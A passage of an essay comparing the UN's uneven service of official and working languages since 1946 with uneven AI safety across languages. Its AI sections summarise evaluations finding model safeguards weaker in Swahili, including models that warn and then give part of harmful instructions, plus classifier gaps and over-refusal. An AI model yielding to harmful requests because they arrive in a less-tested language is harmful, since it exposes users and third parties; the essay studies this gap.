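# UN official and working languages as a precedent for uneven AI safety across languages

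## The comparison and the terms it needs

The United Nations has worked in several languages since its founding in 1945, but it has never served them all equally. On 1 February 1946 the General Assembly, the body in which every member state has a seat, named five official languages (Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) and made English and French the languages of daily business. Speakers of the other three received some language services automatically and had to request the rest.

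Companies that build large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have ended up with a similar-looking arrangement. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers and researchers do most of their safety work in English, while people use the models in many other languages. No published work appears to test the resemblance at length, so anyone who wants to test it has to compare UN documents with AI safety research directly.

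### A delegate in 1947 and a Swahili speaker today

On the afternoon of 18 September 1947, Andrei Vyshinsky, head of the Soviet delegation, addressed the General Assembly at Flushing Meadow in New York. According to Time's *United Nations*, a news report on the session, he spoke in Russian for an hour and a half, and most delegates listened to a translation through earphones. Berggrav's photograph of the hall, in *Second Session of United Nations General Assembly*, shows the Soviet delegates without earphones, since they did not need the translation.

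The United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly* (1947) required interpreters to put any Russian speech into both English and French, so a member of that delegation could count on being understood for the rest of the session. He had a weaker guarantee of understanding other speakers, because the rules required English speeches to be interpreted only into French. The verbatim record of that same afternoon, the UN General Assembly's *Eighty-fourth Plenary Meeting* (1947), is in English and French side by side. The UN had to supply a Russian text only if his delegation asked for one.

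In practice, a Soviet delegate often received more language services than the rules entitled him to. Barrett's *The Real Word Wizards*, a New York Times article of November 1948, describes listeners at the Assembly's Paris session turning the dials on their receivers to any of the five official languages. But this kind of interpretation, delivered while the speaker is still talking, needed special equipment, and the UN Secretary-General's report *Simultaneous Interpretation* (1947) counts only four rooms that had it. Whether the delegate heard a debate in Russian therefore depended partly on the room he was sitting in.

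If someone in Nairobi writes to an AI model in Swahili (called Kiswahili in the language itself and in several of the studies), the model will probably answer in Swahili, but its safeguards are much less certain to work as well as they do in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere gave two models the same prompts in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

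*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a much smaller test on a third model. Out of 75 requests for harmful material, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili. One program handled the translation and another graded the answers, so the count of eight is uncertain. All three models date from 2024, so they are poor evidence of how large the gap is in the newest systems, but they are enough to show that a model can handle a language without protecting its speakers equally well.

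The person in Nairobi can usually count on getting an answer, but very little beyond that is promised in writing. Peppin and colleagues note that developers have no standard practice of listing the languages a model supports. One of the two models in the joint test officially lists only English, though it can work in others. The user has no rulebook to consult and no equivalent of the Soviet delegation's right to ask for what is missing.

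### Terms from the UN

An **official language** is one that an organisation's rules recognise for speeches and important documents. Russian was an official language of the UN in 1947, so a Soviet delegate could give a speech in Russian and the UN would provide the interpreting.

A **working language** is one in which the organisation does its daily business and provides language services without being asked. English and French had this status in 1947, so the record of Vyshinsky's meeting automatically came out in both. *Why It Matters* (2023), from the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library, defines working languages as the ones staff use among themselves. That definition fits the UN today but is too narrow for its early years, when the status also determined which languages delegates would hear and read.

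Under these two definitions, the rules can recognise a language without fully serving it. Chinese, Russian and Spanish were in this position in 1946, when each was an **official but non-working language**. They were still better served than languages with no official status, because the rules provided for resolutions, other important documents and summary records (condensed accounts of what speakers said) in all five official languages, with no request needed.

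For most other papers the three languages had **service on request**, meaning translation that the organisation supplies only when an entitled party asks for it. A Soviet representative who wanted a minor committee paper in Russian had to request it. Only delegations and their representatives had this right, so a Russian-speaking journalist in the press seats did not. When an entitled party made a request, the rules obliged the UN to comply.

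A delegate could also speak a language outside the official five if he brought his own interpreter to translate the speech into English or French. A UN interpreter could then translate that version into the other working language. Interpreting or translating between two languages through a third is called **relay**.

The record of 18 September gives a small example of how the tiers could look to delegates. Oswaldo Aranha of Brazil, whose national language, Portuguese, was not official, presided in French. The delegate of El Salvador spoke English, although he was entitled to speak Spanish. The record gives no reason for either choice, and both men may simply have been comfortable in those languages, but English and French needed the fewest interpreters.

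Swahili is still not an official UN language. The UN uses it regularly in its news service, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library, but a delegate who wanted to address the Assembly in Swahili would have to provide the first interpretation into an official language. The Soviet delegate and the Swahili speaker therefore don't have the same status under the UN's language rules, and a comparison that assumes they do is flawed from the start.

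### Terms from AI safety

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Peppin and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to write hate speech when a user asks for it. In one method, which they used for their own multilingual model, developers train the model on a second "teacher" model's safe answers to dangerous requests, so that it learns to answer the same way.

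A **safety evaluation** is a test of how a model responds to harmful, risky or sensitive requests. In the joint government test, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man at a stated address. The model explained what such a test requires and added some legal cautions. The AI system that marked the answer first passed it because of the cautions, but a human marker failed it because the detail amounted to help. The safety score a study reports for a language can therefore depend on who marks the answers.

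A **safety classifier** is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Gaikwad used one called Llama Guard to label each response safe or unsafe. A company can also put a classifier between the model and the user to block unsafe responses. Classifiers work better in some languages than in others, so a model that is well trained in Swahili can still sit behind a filter that classifies Swahili text poorly.

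**Over-refusal** means declining a request that is in fact harmless. A model that will not explain how to kill a frozen computer program, because of the word "kill", is over-refusing. Researchers have to test for this separately, as *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) does, since a model that refused everything in Swahili would get a perfect score on harmful requests and be of no use to anybody. (Vij and colleagues also ask whether models are "overly cautious", but by that they mean a bare refusal with no reasons or alternatives, which is a different fault.)

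A **low-resource language** has little digital text available for training and testing models. Vij and colleagues count Kiswahili among the lower-resourced languages in their test. Peppin and colleagues estimate that around 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have easily available data, and they stress that a language's resources do not reflect the size of its population. Cantonese, for example, has over 85 million native speakers, but neither model in the joint test listed it as supported.

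**Coverage** is the safety work done for a language: training, testing, classifiers and human review. A **protection gap** is a difference between languages in how well the resulting safeguards work. Thin coverage is a likely cause of a gap, but less coverage does not always mean weaker protection, and English is not always better protected than other languages. In the joint test, both models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages, which surprised the testers.

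### Three meanings of "precedent"

Calling the UN a precedent for anything in AI invites a misunderstanding, because the word has at least three uses.

A precedent can be a cause of present practice, as the 1946 resolution is for the UN itself. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library calls it the basis of the organisation's language policy to this day. No source shows that any AI developer had the UN's rules in mind when deciding which languages to test. According to Peppin and colleagues, safety work has followed text, computing power and researchers, which are concentrated in a few languages and countries.

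A precedent can also be a model to copy. The General Assembly resolution, printed in full in *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the First Committee*, recommended its language rules to the other UN organs, and in June 1946 the Security Council adopted the same five official and two working languages. Someone could argue that AI companies should likewise publish formal language tiers, but that proposal would need a defence on its merits.

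Here, "precedent" means only an earlier case to learn from, which need not have influenced the later one. Gaikwad uses the word this way in citing the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, as a precedent for weak safety testing. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people, and it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. The case is a useful comparison for AI safety because tests that were sound for the people included did not reveal the problem for those left out.

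An analogy is only as good as the match between the cases, and the UN case differs from the oximeter in how visible the problem was. Many people who relied on the oximeter were unaware of its fault, whereas the UN printed its inequality in the rules of procedure, where any delegate could read it. AI may turn out to be closer to the oximeter in this respect.

### The rule of 1946 is no longer the general rule

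The common description of the UN as having six official languages and two working languages is out of date for the organisation as a whole. In 1946, the general rule was full service in two languages, with much of the service in the others available on request. The General Assembly has since made the other languages working languages one by one and added Arabic. Under its current *Rules of procedure*, Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish are all both official and working languages of the Assembly, so on paper none has a lower status. Interpreters translate speeches in any of the six into the other five, and documents are issued in all six.

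The two-language tier survives in the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. UN Geneva's *What multilingualism means to us* names English and French as the Secretariat's working languages, the ones staff use from day to day, and traces this to the 1946 resolution. A few other bodies also have fewer working languages than official ones. The precedent therefore contains two cases, an old arrangement that the Assembly dismantled and a remnant that has lasted some eighty years, and their lessons may differ.

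### The question

At the UN in 1947, a delegate who needed a Russian text and did not have one could not read the document, and he knew it. A Swahili speaker using an AI model gets an answer in Swahili, but may not get the safety protections that should come with it, and cannot tell this from the fluency of the answer.

The people at risk also differ. The UN's arrangement disadvantaged delegates and the governments they represented. A weak safeguard in an AI model can leave the user unprotected, for example during a mental health crisis. Safeguards against harm to the user are **user protection**. A weak safeguard can also let a user get help with harming someone else, and safeguards against that are **misuse protection**. The person harmed may never have used the model and may not speak the language of the request, such as Swahili.

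The two cases also differ in the remedies available. At the UN, a Soviet delegation could ask for a translation and get it, and member states could vote to change the rules, as they eventually did. The closest AI equivalent seems to be Kenya's limited part in the joint government test. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili responses and wrote the Kiswahili analysis but did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records show no right to repeat the test.

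Those differences do not settle the matter, since two cases can differ in many ways and still lead to the same conclusion. They do give reason to check whether the two gaps are alike in what is withheld, who is harmed, who can see the gap and who can have it closed.

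## Official and working languages in the UN's rules

### The nine rules of 1946

The language rules that the General Assembly adopted on 1 February 1946 run to fewer than 300 words, but delegates agreed on them only after a long argument. About two-fifths of the member states spoke Spanish, and their delegates were reluctant to accept a lower standing for it. But a third working language would have made meetings longer, which nobody wanted, because interpreters mostly waited for a speaker to finish and then repeated the whole speech in another language. With two working languages, delegates already sat through an English speech twice.

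The compromise set two working languages and five official ones. The First Committee, which handles political and security matters, approved it unanimously on 29 January. Norway's delegate called languages a controversial issue "now solved to the satisfaction of all delegations", according to the record of that meeting (United Nations, 1946). Three days later the full Assembly adopted the rules without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Rules of procedure concerning languages* (1946).

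Rule 1 of the annex that the UN General Assembly adopted lists the languages. Rules 2 to 8 assign services to them:

| Service | English and French | Chinese, Russian and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of a speech given in the language (rules 2 and 3) | Into the other working language | Into English and French |
| Interpretation of other speeches into the language (rules 2 and 3) | Automatic | None |
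| Verbatim records (rule 5) | Automatic | On a delegation's request |
| Summary records (rule 6) | Automatic | Automatic |
| The UN's Journal (rule 7) | Automatic | None |
| Resolutions and other important documents (rule 8) | Automatic | Automatic |
| All other documents (rule 8) | Automatic, by implication | On a representative's request |

The rules don't explicitly state that ordinary documents are published in English and French, but rule 8 makes little sense otherwise. Rule 4 lets delegates speak another language if they bring their own interpreter. Rule 9 lets any UN organ decide to publish its documents in additional languages, and the UN later began translating into German under the Assembly's version of this rule.

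The rules don't define an "important" document or set a deadline for requested translations. A delegation could therefore have a right to a Russian text and still receive it after the vote it was needed for.

Rule 1 refers to all UN organs except the International Court of Justice, but the resolution containing it only recommends the rules to the other organs. Each organ had to adopt them for itself and could later change them at its own pace.

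### A speech in Russian

Suppose that in 1946 a Soviet delegate speaks in Russian and a French delegate answers in French. UN interpreters translate the Russian speech into English and French, but the French reply only into English. If the Soviet delegate knows neither language, he can't understand the reply unless a colleague translates it for him.

The written record is uneven in the same way. The verbatim record gives the Soviet delegate's own words only in translation unless his delegation asks for a Russian text.

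Speakers of Chinese, Russian and Spanish thus had a right to be understood when they used their own languages, but no right to follow the proceedings in them. This affected whom a government could send. In an April 1949 budget debate, the Chinese delegate, Hsia, explained that his government had difficulty choosing representatives for the Assembly because they had to know English or French (United Nations, 1949). The United States and France did not have to screen their diplomats in this way.

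### Counting the directions

One way to measure the inequality is to count directions of interpretation. Russian into English is one direction, and English into Russian is another.

The 1946 rules covered eight language directions: two between the working languages, English and French, and six from Chinese, Russian and Spanish into each of those two. Treating all five languages equally would have required 20 directions, from each language into the other four. The two-tier system left out 12, all of them into Chinese, Russian or Spanish.

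Rule 52 of the UN General Assembly's current rules of procedure requires interpretation from each of six languages into the other five, which makes 30 directions of interpretation.

With *n* official languages, of which *w* are working languages, the number of directions is *w* × (*n* − 1), because speeches are interpreted into each working language from all the other official ones. Promoting one of the original five from official to working status therefore always added four directions. Arabic added ten, five into Arabic and five out of it, because it had not already been an official language.

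One interpreter can, however, cover several directions. Someone who understands Russian, Spanish and French can interpret from all three into English. The United Nations' 1947 report on simultaneous interpretation gives the example of a meeting with speakers in four languages whose members had agreed to listen in English only, or in French only, and for which three or four interpreters were enough. The number of directions is therefore a fair measure of what the rules promised, but a poor guide to how much was spent on interpreters' wages.

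### How languages moved up

The arrangement that had satisfied all delegations lasted less than three years before the Assembly began to change it.

| Date | Decision of the General Assembly | For, against, abstaining | Directions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 1946 | Five official languages, with English and French as working languages | No vote | 8 |
| 7 December 1948 | Spanish becomes a working language | 32, 20, 5 | 12 |
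| 11 May 1949 | Russian and Chinese stay as they are | 24, 18, 10 on Russian; no vote on Chinese | 12 |
| 21 December 1968 | Russian becomes a working language | 81, 17, 24 | 16 |
| 18 December 1973 | Chinese becomes a working language; Arabic becomes official and working | No vote | 30, or 20 in bodies without Arabic |

Spanish became a working language against the advice of the Secretary-General and two budget bodies: the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small body that reviews UN spending, and the Fifth Committee, in which all member states discuss the budget. Mexico proposed an amendment in the full Assembly to reverse the Fifth Committee's recommendation, and it passed. The United Nations table of resolutions lists the final vote as 32 to 20. The Assembly did not overturn the Fifth Committee on any other occasion in that part of the session. The Soviet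 delegation tried to add Russian at the same meeting, but the chair ruled the proposal out of order.

The Soviet Union and China returned with separate proposals in the spring of 1949. The debate that followed contains the fullest arguments for and against equal service, and much of it was about cost.

#### Cost

The Secretary-General estimated that a full year of Russian as a working language would cost an extra $621,474, and a full year of Chinese $1,083,043, according to the Fifth Committee's report, *Proposals for the Adoption of Russian and Chinese as Working Languages* (United Nations, 1949). The Secretariat's estimate for Spanish had been only $347,466.

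Soldatov, the Soviet delegate, called the new estimates tendentious. He said the Secretariat had put the cost of translating documents at $269,398 for Russian but $70,000 for Spanish, even though nineteen delegations needed documents in Spanish, far more than would need them in Russian. He added that Russian-speaking delegations would no longer need so many English and French copies. He thought the true cost was about $300,000.

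Hsia went through the Chinese estimate line by line. The Secretariat had assumed that the Assembly's six main committees would each meet twice a day, which they rarely did, and that a Chinese translator could manage four pages a day, though Hsia thought five was possible. It also wanted an expensive printing process where a duplicating machine would do. Hsia reduced the estimate to $265,874.

Pelt, the official in charge of conference services, replied that the Russian and Spanish figures were not comparable because the Russian figure was a gross cost for a whole year and the Spanish figure was a net cost. That would explain some of the difference, but the Fifth Committee's report describes the Russian figure as net, so it is hard to say who was right. The Advisory Committee, which opposed both proposals, thought the combined estimate for the first year was too high by at least $500,000,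 almost a third of the total. The estimates were evidently rough, though this doesn't show that the Secretariat inflated them on purpose.

#### Delay

Opponents also argued that more working languages would slow the Assembly down. As applied to speeches, this argument was weaker by 1949 than in 1946, because a 1947 UN resolution had made simultaneous interpretation a permanent service. Where the UN used it, an extra language did not make a meeting longer.

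Opponents expected serious delays in distributing documents while the Assembly was trying to speed up its work. They also feared that delegates would spend their time making five texts agree instead of discussing their content. Several delegations wanted to see how the "experiment" with Spanish turned out before trying anything else.

#### Equality

Supporters argued that after the promotion of Spanish, refusing Russian and Chinese would discriminate against more than 600 million people. By their count, four times as many people understood Russian and Chinese as understood Spanish. They also cited the part both peoples had played in winning the war. Hsia added that the Assembly had accepted a non-European official language as a sign of human solidarity, and that keeping all the working languages European to save money would damage that solidarity.

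Opponents replied that the number of people who spoke a language was no reason to print working papers in it, because Assembly documents were for the use of fifty-eight member governments. The UN could inform the public through its information department, they said. They considered Spanish different because it was the mother tongue of almost a third of the member states. If culture and wartime sacrifice were to count, they argued, the same case could be made for other languages. They also said the existing service was good enough that the extra spending would bring little benefit.

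This last point is the hardest to accept, given what Hsia had said about choosing delegates. People who don't depend on a service may think it is good enough when it isn't.

The Fifth Committee rejected Russian by 28 votes to 8 and Chinese by 27 to 6. China voted for the Soviet proposal, but the Soviet Union abstained on the Chinese one. The full Assembly's vote on Russian two weeks later was much closer, at 24 to 18, but the text had been amended, so the two votes were not on the same question.

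#### Russian in 1968 and Chinese in 1973

Russian became a working language of the General Assembly in 1968, about two decades after Spanish. The United Nations table for that year shows that the same resolution also addressed whether the Security Council should have Russian and Spanish as working languages. Spanish still did not have that status in the Council, which added both languages in January 1969.

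China voted no this time (United Nations, 1968). The Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat, and the Assembly had rejected its amendment to make Chinese a working language too. The objection to the resolution was that it would leave Chinese as the only official language without working status.

This lasted five years. The People's Republic of China took over China's seat in 1971, and on 18 December 1973 the Assembly made Chinese a working language without a vote, according to the United Nations table for that session. The United Nations' *Draft Resolution* (1974), with which the Security Council prepared to do the same, explains that four of the five official languages were already working languages and that Chinese should have the same status "in the interest of efficiency".

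In 1949 the Secretary-General warned that more working languages might seriously hamper efficiency. Nobody seems to have shown in the meantime that his cost estimates were wrong. The order of the promotions is easier to explain with votes and political standing. Spanish had the most member states behind it and moved up first. Chinese moved up last of the original five, although it had the most speakers. Each state has one vote in the assembly, so a language spoken in nineteen countries has an advantage over one spoken by far more people in a single country.

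### Arabic, and who paid for it

Arabic had no official status in the Assembly before 1973, when it became an official and a working language at the same time. The new rules, printed in the United Nations' *Inclusion of Chinese among the working languages of the General Assembly* (1973), gave the other five languages equal service in the Assembly, its committees and its subcommittees from 1 January 1974, but limited Arabic to the Assembly and its Main Committees. Today's rules no longer contain that limit.

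Arabic was also funded differently. In 1949, the budget committees had treated the cost of a new working language as a burden on all member states. At the end of resolution 3190 (XXVIII), the General Assembly noted with appreciation that the Arab member states would collectively pay for Arabic during the first three years (United Nations, 1973).

The United Nations (1973) record of the Fifth Committee's debate on 14 December gives an estimated cost of $5.6 million for 1974 and 1975. Part of this was for building extra interpreters' booths in the General Assembly Hall and seven conference rooms, and for installing 6,740 switches at delegates' seats. The Secretary-General had suggested giving Arabic the channel that carried the speaker's own voice. This would have cost $238,000 instead of $1.2 million, but the Advisory Committee doubted that member states would accept it.

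Several delegates made clear that the offer to pay had helped. Somalia's delegate said that cost, the main drawback in the past, was no longer a problem. Kuwait, which expected to pay the largest share, pointed out that adoption would cost the UN nothing extra for the time being. Pakistan would have supported Arabic even without the offer.

Syria agreed to pay but objected to the principle. Its delegate said that Arab countries should not have to cover the cost of including their language, and that they were doing so only because the UN's budget was in deficit. He had a point, since the Arab states were already helping to pay for English and French through that budget.

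The United States supported the resolution and drew a different lesson from it. Its delegate proposed that all delegations should pay for the language services they chose to use, including English. He warned that each further language raised the total cost by "an almost geometrical progression". As arithmetic this is an exaggeration. In a geometrical progression the total grows by the same percentage each time, but going from five equal languages to six raises the number of directions by half, and going from six to seven raises it by 40 per cent. For documents the increase is smaller still, because a new language means one more version of each text. (Adding a language to an AI model's safety tests is probably closer to the document case, since each language needs its own tests but no test for every pair.)

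The Fifth Committee approved Arabic by consensus that afternoon. The Arab states' promise expired at the end of 1976, and the Advisory Committee had already tried to estimate what Arabic would cost in 1977.

### German, a service without the status

In December 1972, as the two German states prepared to join the UN, the scholar Ruprecht Paqué published an article calling for a German translation unit within the organisation. According to the United Nations (2025) history of the service, the argument was that German-speaking countries would then share one set of UN terms instead of each producing their own.

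The Assembly agreed in resolution 3355 (XXIX) of December 1974. It welcomed assurances from East Germany, West Germany and Austria that they would share the costs until further notice, according to the resolution's German text, the United Nations' *Übersetzung bestimmter offizieller Dokumente der Generalversammlung sowie der Resolutionen des Sicherheitsrats* (2024). Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Liechtenstein now fund the section, according to the United Nations' *What UN documents are available in German?*. The section translates Security Council resolutions and decisions, a selection of Assembly resolutions and the outcome documents of major conferences.

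German is still neither an official nor a working language, and UN interpreters don't have to interpret speeches into it. The German-speaking states have paid for half a century to get a selection of documents in German, while the Arab states paid for three years and obtained a permanent place for Arabic in the rules. The German-speaking states appear to have wanted reliable texts more than status, so the arrangement may suit them well, but it is only open to countries that can afford it.

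### What equality on paper covers

Today's rules 51 to 57 follow the same order as the 1946 rules, but under rules 54 and 56, records and documents are now produced in all six languages without anyone having to request them. Rules 53 and 57 keep the old provisions for speeches and publications in other languages.

The Assembly's rules bind only the Assembly. The Secretariat still works in English and French. In 1995 Australia proposed an amendment to a resolution on multilingualism that listed six official languages for the Economic and Social Council but only three working languages: English, French and Spanish (United Nations, 1995).

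The UN also recognises a legal equality between languages that doesn't depend on the services it provides in them. Article 111 of the UN Charter makes its Chinese, French, Russian, English and Spanish texts equally authentic, so each has the same legal force and none is a mere translation of another. In 1946, a Chinese delegate could already rely on the Chinese text of the Charter in a legal argument, but he had no right to hear the debate in Chinese and needed English or French to follow it.

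Equal authenticity creates a problem when the texts differ. The best-known dispute of this kind at the UN is about Security Council resolution 242, adopted unanimously on 22 November 1967, after the Six-Day War. The English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel and others have read this as allowing withdrawal from only some of the territories, because neither "the" nor "all" appears before "territories". The French text has "des territoires occupés". "Des" here is a contraction of "de" and "les", meaning "from the", so the phrase most naturally refers to the occupied territories as a whole.

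Supporters of the narrower reading point out that Britain drafted the resolution in English and that its backers resisted pressure to add "the" or "all". They also say that French often needs an article where English does not. Supporters of the broader reading answer that the French text has equal standing, as France's representative told the Council right after the vote, and that the preamble rejects the acquisition of territory by war. Article 111 covers only the Charter, so it does not settle the matter. The usual rule for treaties in several languages is to look for the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of their purpose. But a Security Council resolution is not a treaty, and the two sides also disagree about the purpose.

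English and French were the Council's two working languages in 1967 and had the fullest service the UN offered. Delegates could compare the two texts before they voted. The vagueness of the English probably helped to get a unanimous vote, so a more careful French translation might only have reproduced the ambiguity.

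## What speakers of the other languages lose at the UN

Most language problems at the UN are more ordinary than the dispute over resolution 242. For example, a press release is available in only two languages, or a company can't read a call for bids. Whether these problems affect someone depends on which of three groups the language they rely on belongs to.

Speakers of English and French can use their languages with both the General Assembly and the Secretariat, while speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish can count on this only in the Assembly. Everyone else, including native speakers of Hindi, Swahili and Portuguese, has no general right to service in their own language from either body. Many of them also speak one of the six official languages. A Kenyan diplomat who grew up speaking Swahili can negotiate in English and lose little, but a farmer who speaks only Swahili can't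 switch to an official language.

In resolution 78/330, *Multilingualism* (2024), the UN General Assembly emphasised "the paramount importance of the equality of the six official languages", a principle that covers only those six. But under the United Nations Strategic Framework on Multilingualism, which the Secretariat issued the same year, equal treatment applies strictly to work with mandated deadlines and procedures, meaning official reports, statements by the Secretary-General and interpretation at meetings of UN bodies. For other work, many departments told the drafters that they had no specific mandate and lacked guidance and dedicated money.

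### Official documents

The formal part of the system works well by the UN's own measure. In *Multilingualism* (United Nations, 2024), a report to the Assembly, the Secretary-General puts compliance with "simultaneous issuance" at 100 per cent since 2017. Under this rule, the UN releases each official document in all the required languages at once, so a Russian-speaking delegate can read it as soon as an English-speaking one. According to the Strategic Framework, the Secretariat translated 243 million words in 2022 and provided simultaneous interpretation at 21,511 meetings.

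The UN can record 100 per cent compliance even when translations are late. If the Chinese version of a report takes three extra weeks, the UN can hold back the other five versions until it is ready, so everyone gets the report late. This shared delay may be the best feature of the rule, because it gives English speakers a reason to care whether the Chinese translation is finished.

The World Health Organization's governing assembly also asked in 1997 that no document for its main meetings go out until all six language versions were ready. Lozinskiy (2020) describes this request in *Multilingualism in the United Nations system*, a review for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's oversight body. For publications not covered by such rules, UN departments in several cases released the English version first and the others once they had found the money.

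The UN can fail for years to follow even a clear language rule. The General Assembly's rule 55 requires the UN's Journal to appear in all the Assembly's languages while the Assembly is in session. According to Lozinskiy, the Secretariat long published the Journal year-round in English and French, but only from September to December in the other four languages. It began publishing in all six year-round in 2018, after member states called on it to apply the rule. When Lozinskiy was writing, the section on unofficial meetings still appeared only in English and French.

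### Drafting and hiring

The six official languages are not on an equal footing when a text is drafted, even if all six versions are released together. The Secretary-General's report on multilingualism and Lozinskiy's review both carry the note "Original: English". Two documents are weak evidence about the thousands that the UN issues, but its job advertisements also favour English. The Secretary-General reports that about 99 per cent of the openings the Secretariat published between 2020 and 2023 required English, and only 2.61 per cent asked for either English or French, though the Assembly has repeatedly requested that openings accept either language unless the job needs a particular one.

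French is still a working language of the Secretariat, but it is used much less than it once was. Staff can read all of the roughly 1,300 stories published for a global audience on the Secretariat's intranet each year in both English and French, but less than 1 per cent of monthly views are of content in French. French speakers may not need the translations, or people who had to know English to get the job may have become used to reading it.

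A 2022 staff survey about languages gives some support to the second explanation. About 62 per cent of respondents whose main language was French disagreed that they were free to work in any of their department's working languages, the highest share of any language group. Only 9.5 per cent of staff took part, though, and those with a grievance about languages were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower.

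Lozinskiy describes English as the lingua franca of most organisations in the UN system. In practice, English ranks alone at the top of the Secretariat's languages, with French some way below it. French had a formal claim to equal treatment, but this didn't make managers hire people who could work in it.

### Press releases, websites and contracts

In 1947 the UN's language rules mainly disadvantaged delegates. A delegate from Russia or Mexico now gets nearly all official business in Russian or Spanish, and the remaining disadvantages mostly affect people outside the meeting room.

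In resolution 78/330, the General Assembly regretted that the UN still issued its meetings coverage, daily press releases and Security Council press statements only in English and French. A reporter in Lima can read a resolution in Spanish but has to use English or French to follow the UN's own account of the debate, which takes longer and makes mistakes more likely.

The language coverage of UN websites depends on who runs them. The Department of Global Communications, the UN's public information office, oversees 260 sites on the un.org domain as well as the UN's news service and several specialised sites. It offers 94 per cent of these in all six official languages, with similar content in each. Sites run by other parts of the Secretariat are available in anywhere from one language to more than six, and short-lived content such as news is often mostly in English.

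Lozinskiy found in 2020 that the websites of UN bodies in Vienna ranged from the trade law commission's, which was in all six official languages, to that of the Office for Outer Space Affairs, which was essentially in English only. The UN Alliance of Civilizations, which promotes dialogue between cultures, also had a site in only one language.

Under a 2022 instruction, a UN department that wants a new site on the un.org domain must first commit to the language standards or obtain a waiver. The Department of Global Communications granted 18 temporary waivers between 2021 and 2023. But it is not responsible for checking that sites continue to comply, so a department can make the commitment, receive its web address and later let five of the six language versions go out of date.

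Speakers of the other languages can lose more over contracts. The UN publishes many of its calls for bids only in English, and some field offices translate the main documents informally when they have the resources. The English version prevails in a dispute, so a company that relied on a Spanish translation could discover that it had agreed to different terms. Equal authenticity, which protects the Chinese or Russian text of the UN Charter, doesn't extend to these documents.

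Official status is an unreliable guide to which languages get a service. In 2021 and 2022 the UN's procurement publication, Development Business, issued 30,425 notices in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. That list includes Portuguese, which is not an official UN language, and leaves out Chinese, which is.

### Languages outside the six

The UN does a lot of work in unofficial languages. Its news service publishes daily in Hindi, Swahili and Portuguese as well as the six official languages. Its local information centres maintain websites in 35 languages, and their staff translate or produce material in many more. A Swahili speaker may therefore find more to read than the language's lack of official status would suggest.

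Speakers of other languages have no dependable claim to translation. After the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, several member states arranged translations into their own languages. According to the United Nations, the pact became available in 27 languages beyond the official six, and the 33 together are the native languages of more than 3.5 billion people. That is a large achievement, but because the effort is voluntary, a translation's availability depends on whether a government or donor takes an interest.

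The General Assembly asked the Secretariat to translate all peacekeeping training documents into the six official languages, but the relevant account provided no money for it. The Department of Peace Operations drew up a list of priorities and asked member states to help. Lozinskiy notes that donors chose which translations to fund. If this can happen with official languages, languages with no status at the UN are in an even weaker position.

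Local staff can fill some of the gaps, and respondents to the 2022 survey reported more than 200 mother tongues. But departments did not consistently ask for local languages when hiring, and the Strategic Framework found that staff in important field jobs sometimes did not speak the official language most useful in their region. It also warned that expecting local people to adapt to the UN's working languages could create imbalances of power.

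### The budget crisis of 2025 and 2026

The UN was already short of cash in 2024, when the General Assembly noted with concern that savings measures were affecting language services, including recruitment for vacant posts in all six official languages. For 2026, the Secretary-General proposed a budget of $3.238 billion, $577 million (15.1 per cent) less than the 2025 budget, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations.

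This figure covers the Secretariat's work in general, so it doesn't measure how much interpretation or translation was lost. One way to tell a general loss from one that affects only some languages is to check whether English speakers lost the service too. Cancelling a meeting affects speakers of every language, while holding it without Russian interpretation affects only people who rely on Russian.

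The Assembly's own rules require interpretation in all six languages, so savings there are more likely to mean fewer meetings or shorter documents for everyone. Websites and local-language material have weaker protection. In 2022, before the current crisis, the UN's Development Coordination Office lost its professional language support to budget cuts. It turned to UN volunteers for some of the translation but struggled to produce enough at the required speed. The office could still publish in English, so this was strictly a loss of language service.

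On 4 September 2026 the Assembly adopted a new resolution on multilingualism without a vote. Introducing it, Andorra's representative said the resolution expressed deep concern that the cash crisis was "particularly affecting multilingualism", according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *General Assembly*. "Particularly" suggests that language services had suffered more than other services. The speech gave no figures, so it is better evidence of what member states believed than of how many hours of interpretation they had lost.

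The negotiators' main priority was a resolution with no budgetary implications, and the Secretariat confirmed in writing that it had none. In response to a general request for shorter resolutions, they also cut the text from 92 paragraphs to 41, which presumably made it cheaper to translate. So the Assembly was worried about money for languages but not ready to provide more through this resolution.

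In 2026 the General Assembly encouraged the Secretary-General to use machine translation and AI-assisted drafting tools, with human oversight and quality control. This was a change of emphasis from 2024, when it asked for human oversight of translation tools in online publishing and warned about the errors in unedited machine translation.

How much machine translation helps will depend on who checks it. The Secretary-General's 2024 report says that better language technology could bring benefits but was expected to shrink the pool of language professionals, whom the UN would still need to check machine output. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime already uses automatic translation without quality control on SHERLOC, its website of laws and other resources on crime. It warns readers of this in a disclaimer at the top of each page.

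### When a lost service costs someone protection

Most of the losses described so far are of time, money or opportunity. They become losses of protection when someone needs the words to avoid harm or claim a right and can't get them in time another way. In the cases below, the person who lacks the language is the one at risk, so these cases are closer to user protection in AI than to misuse protection.

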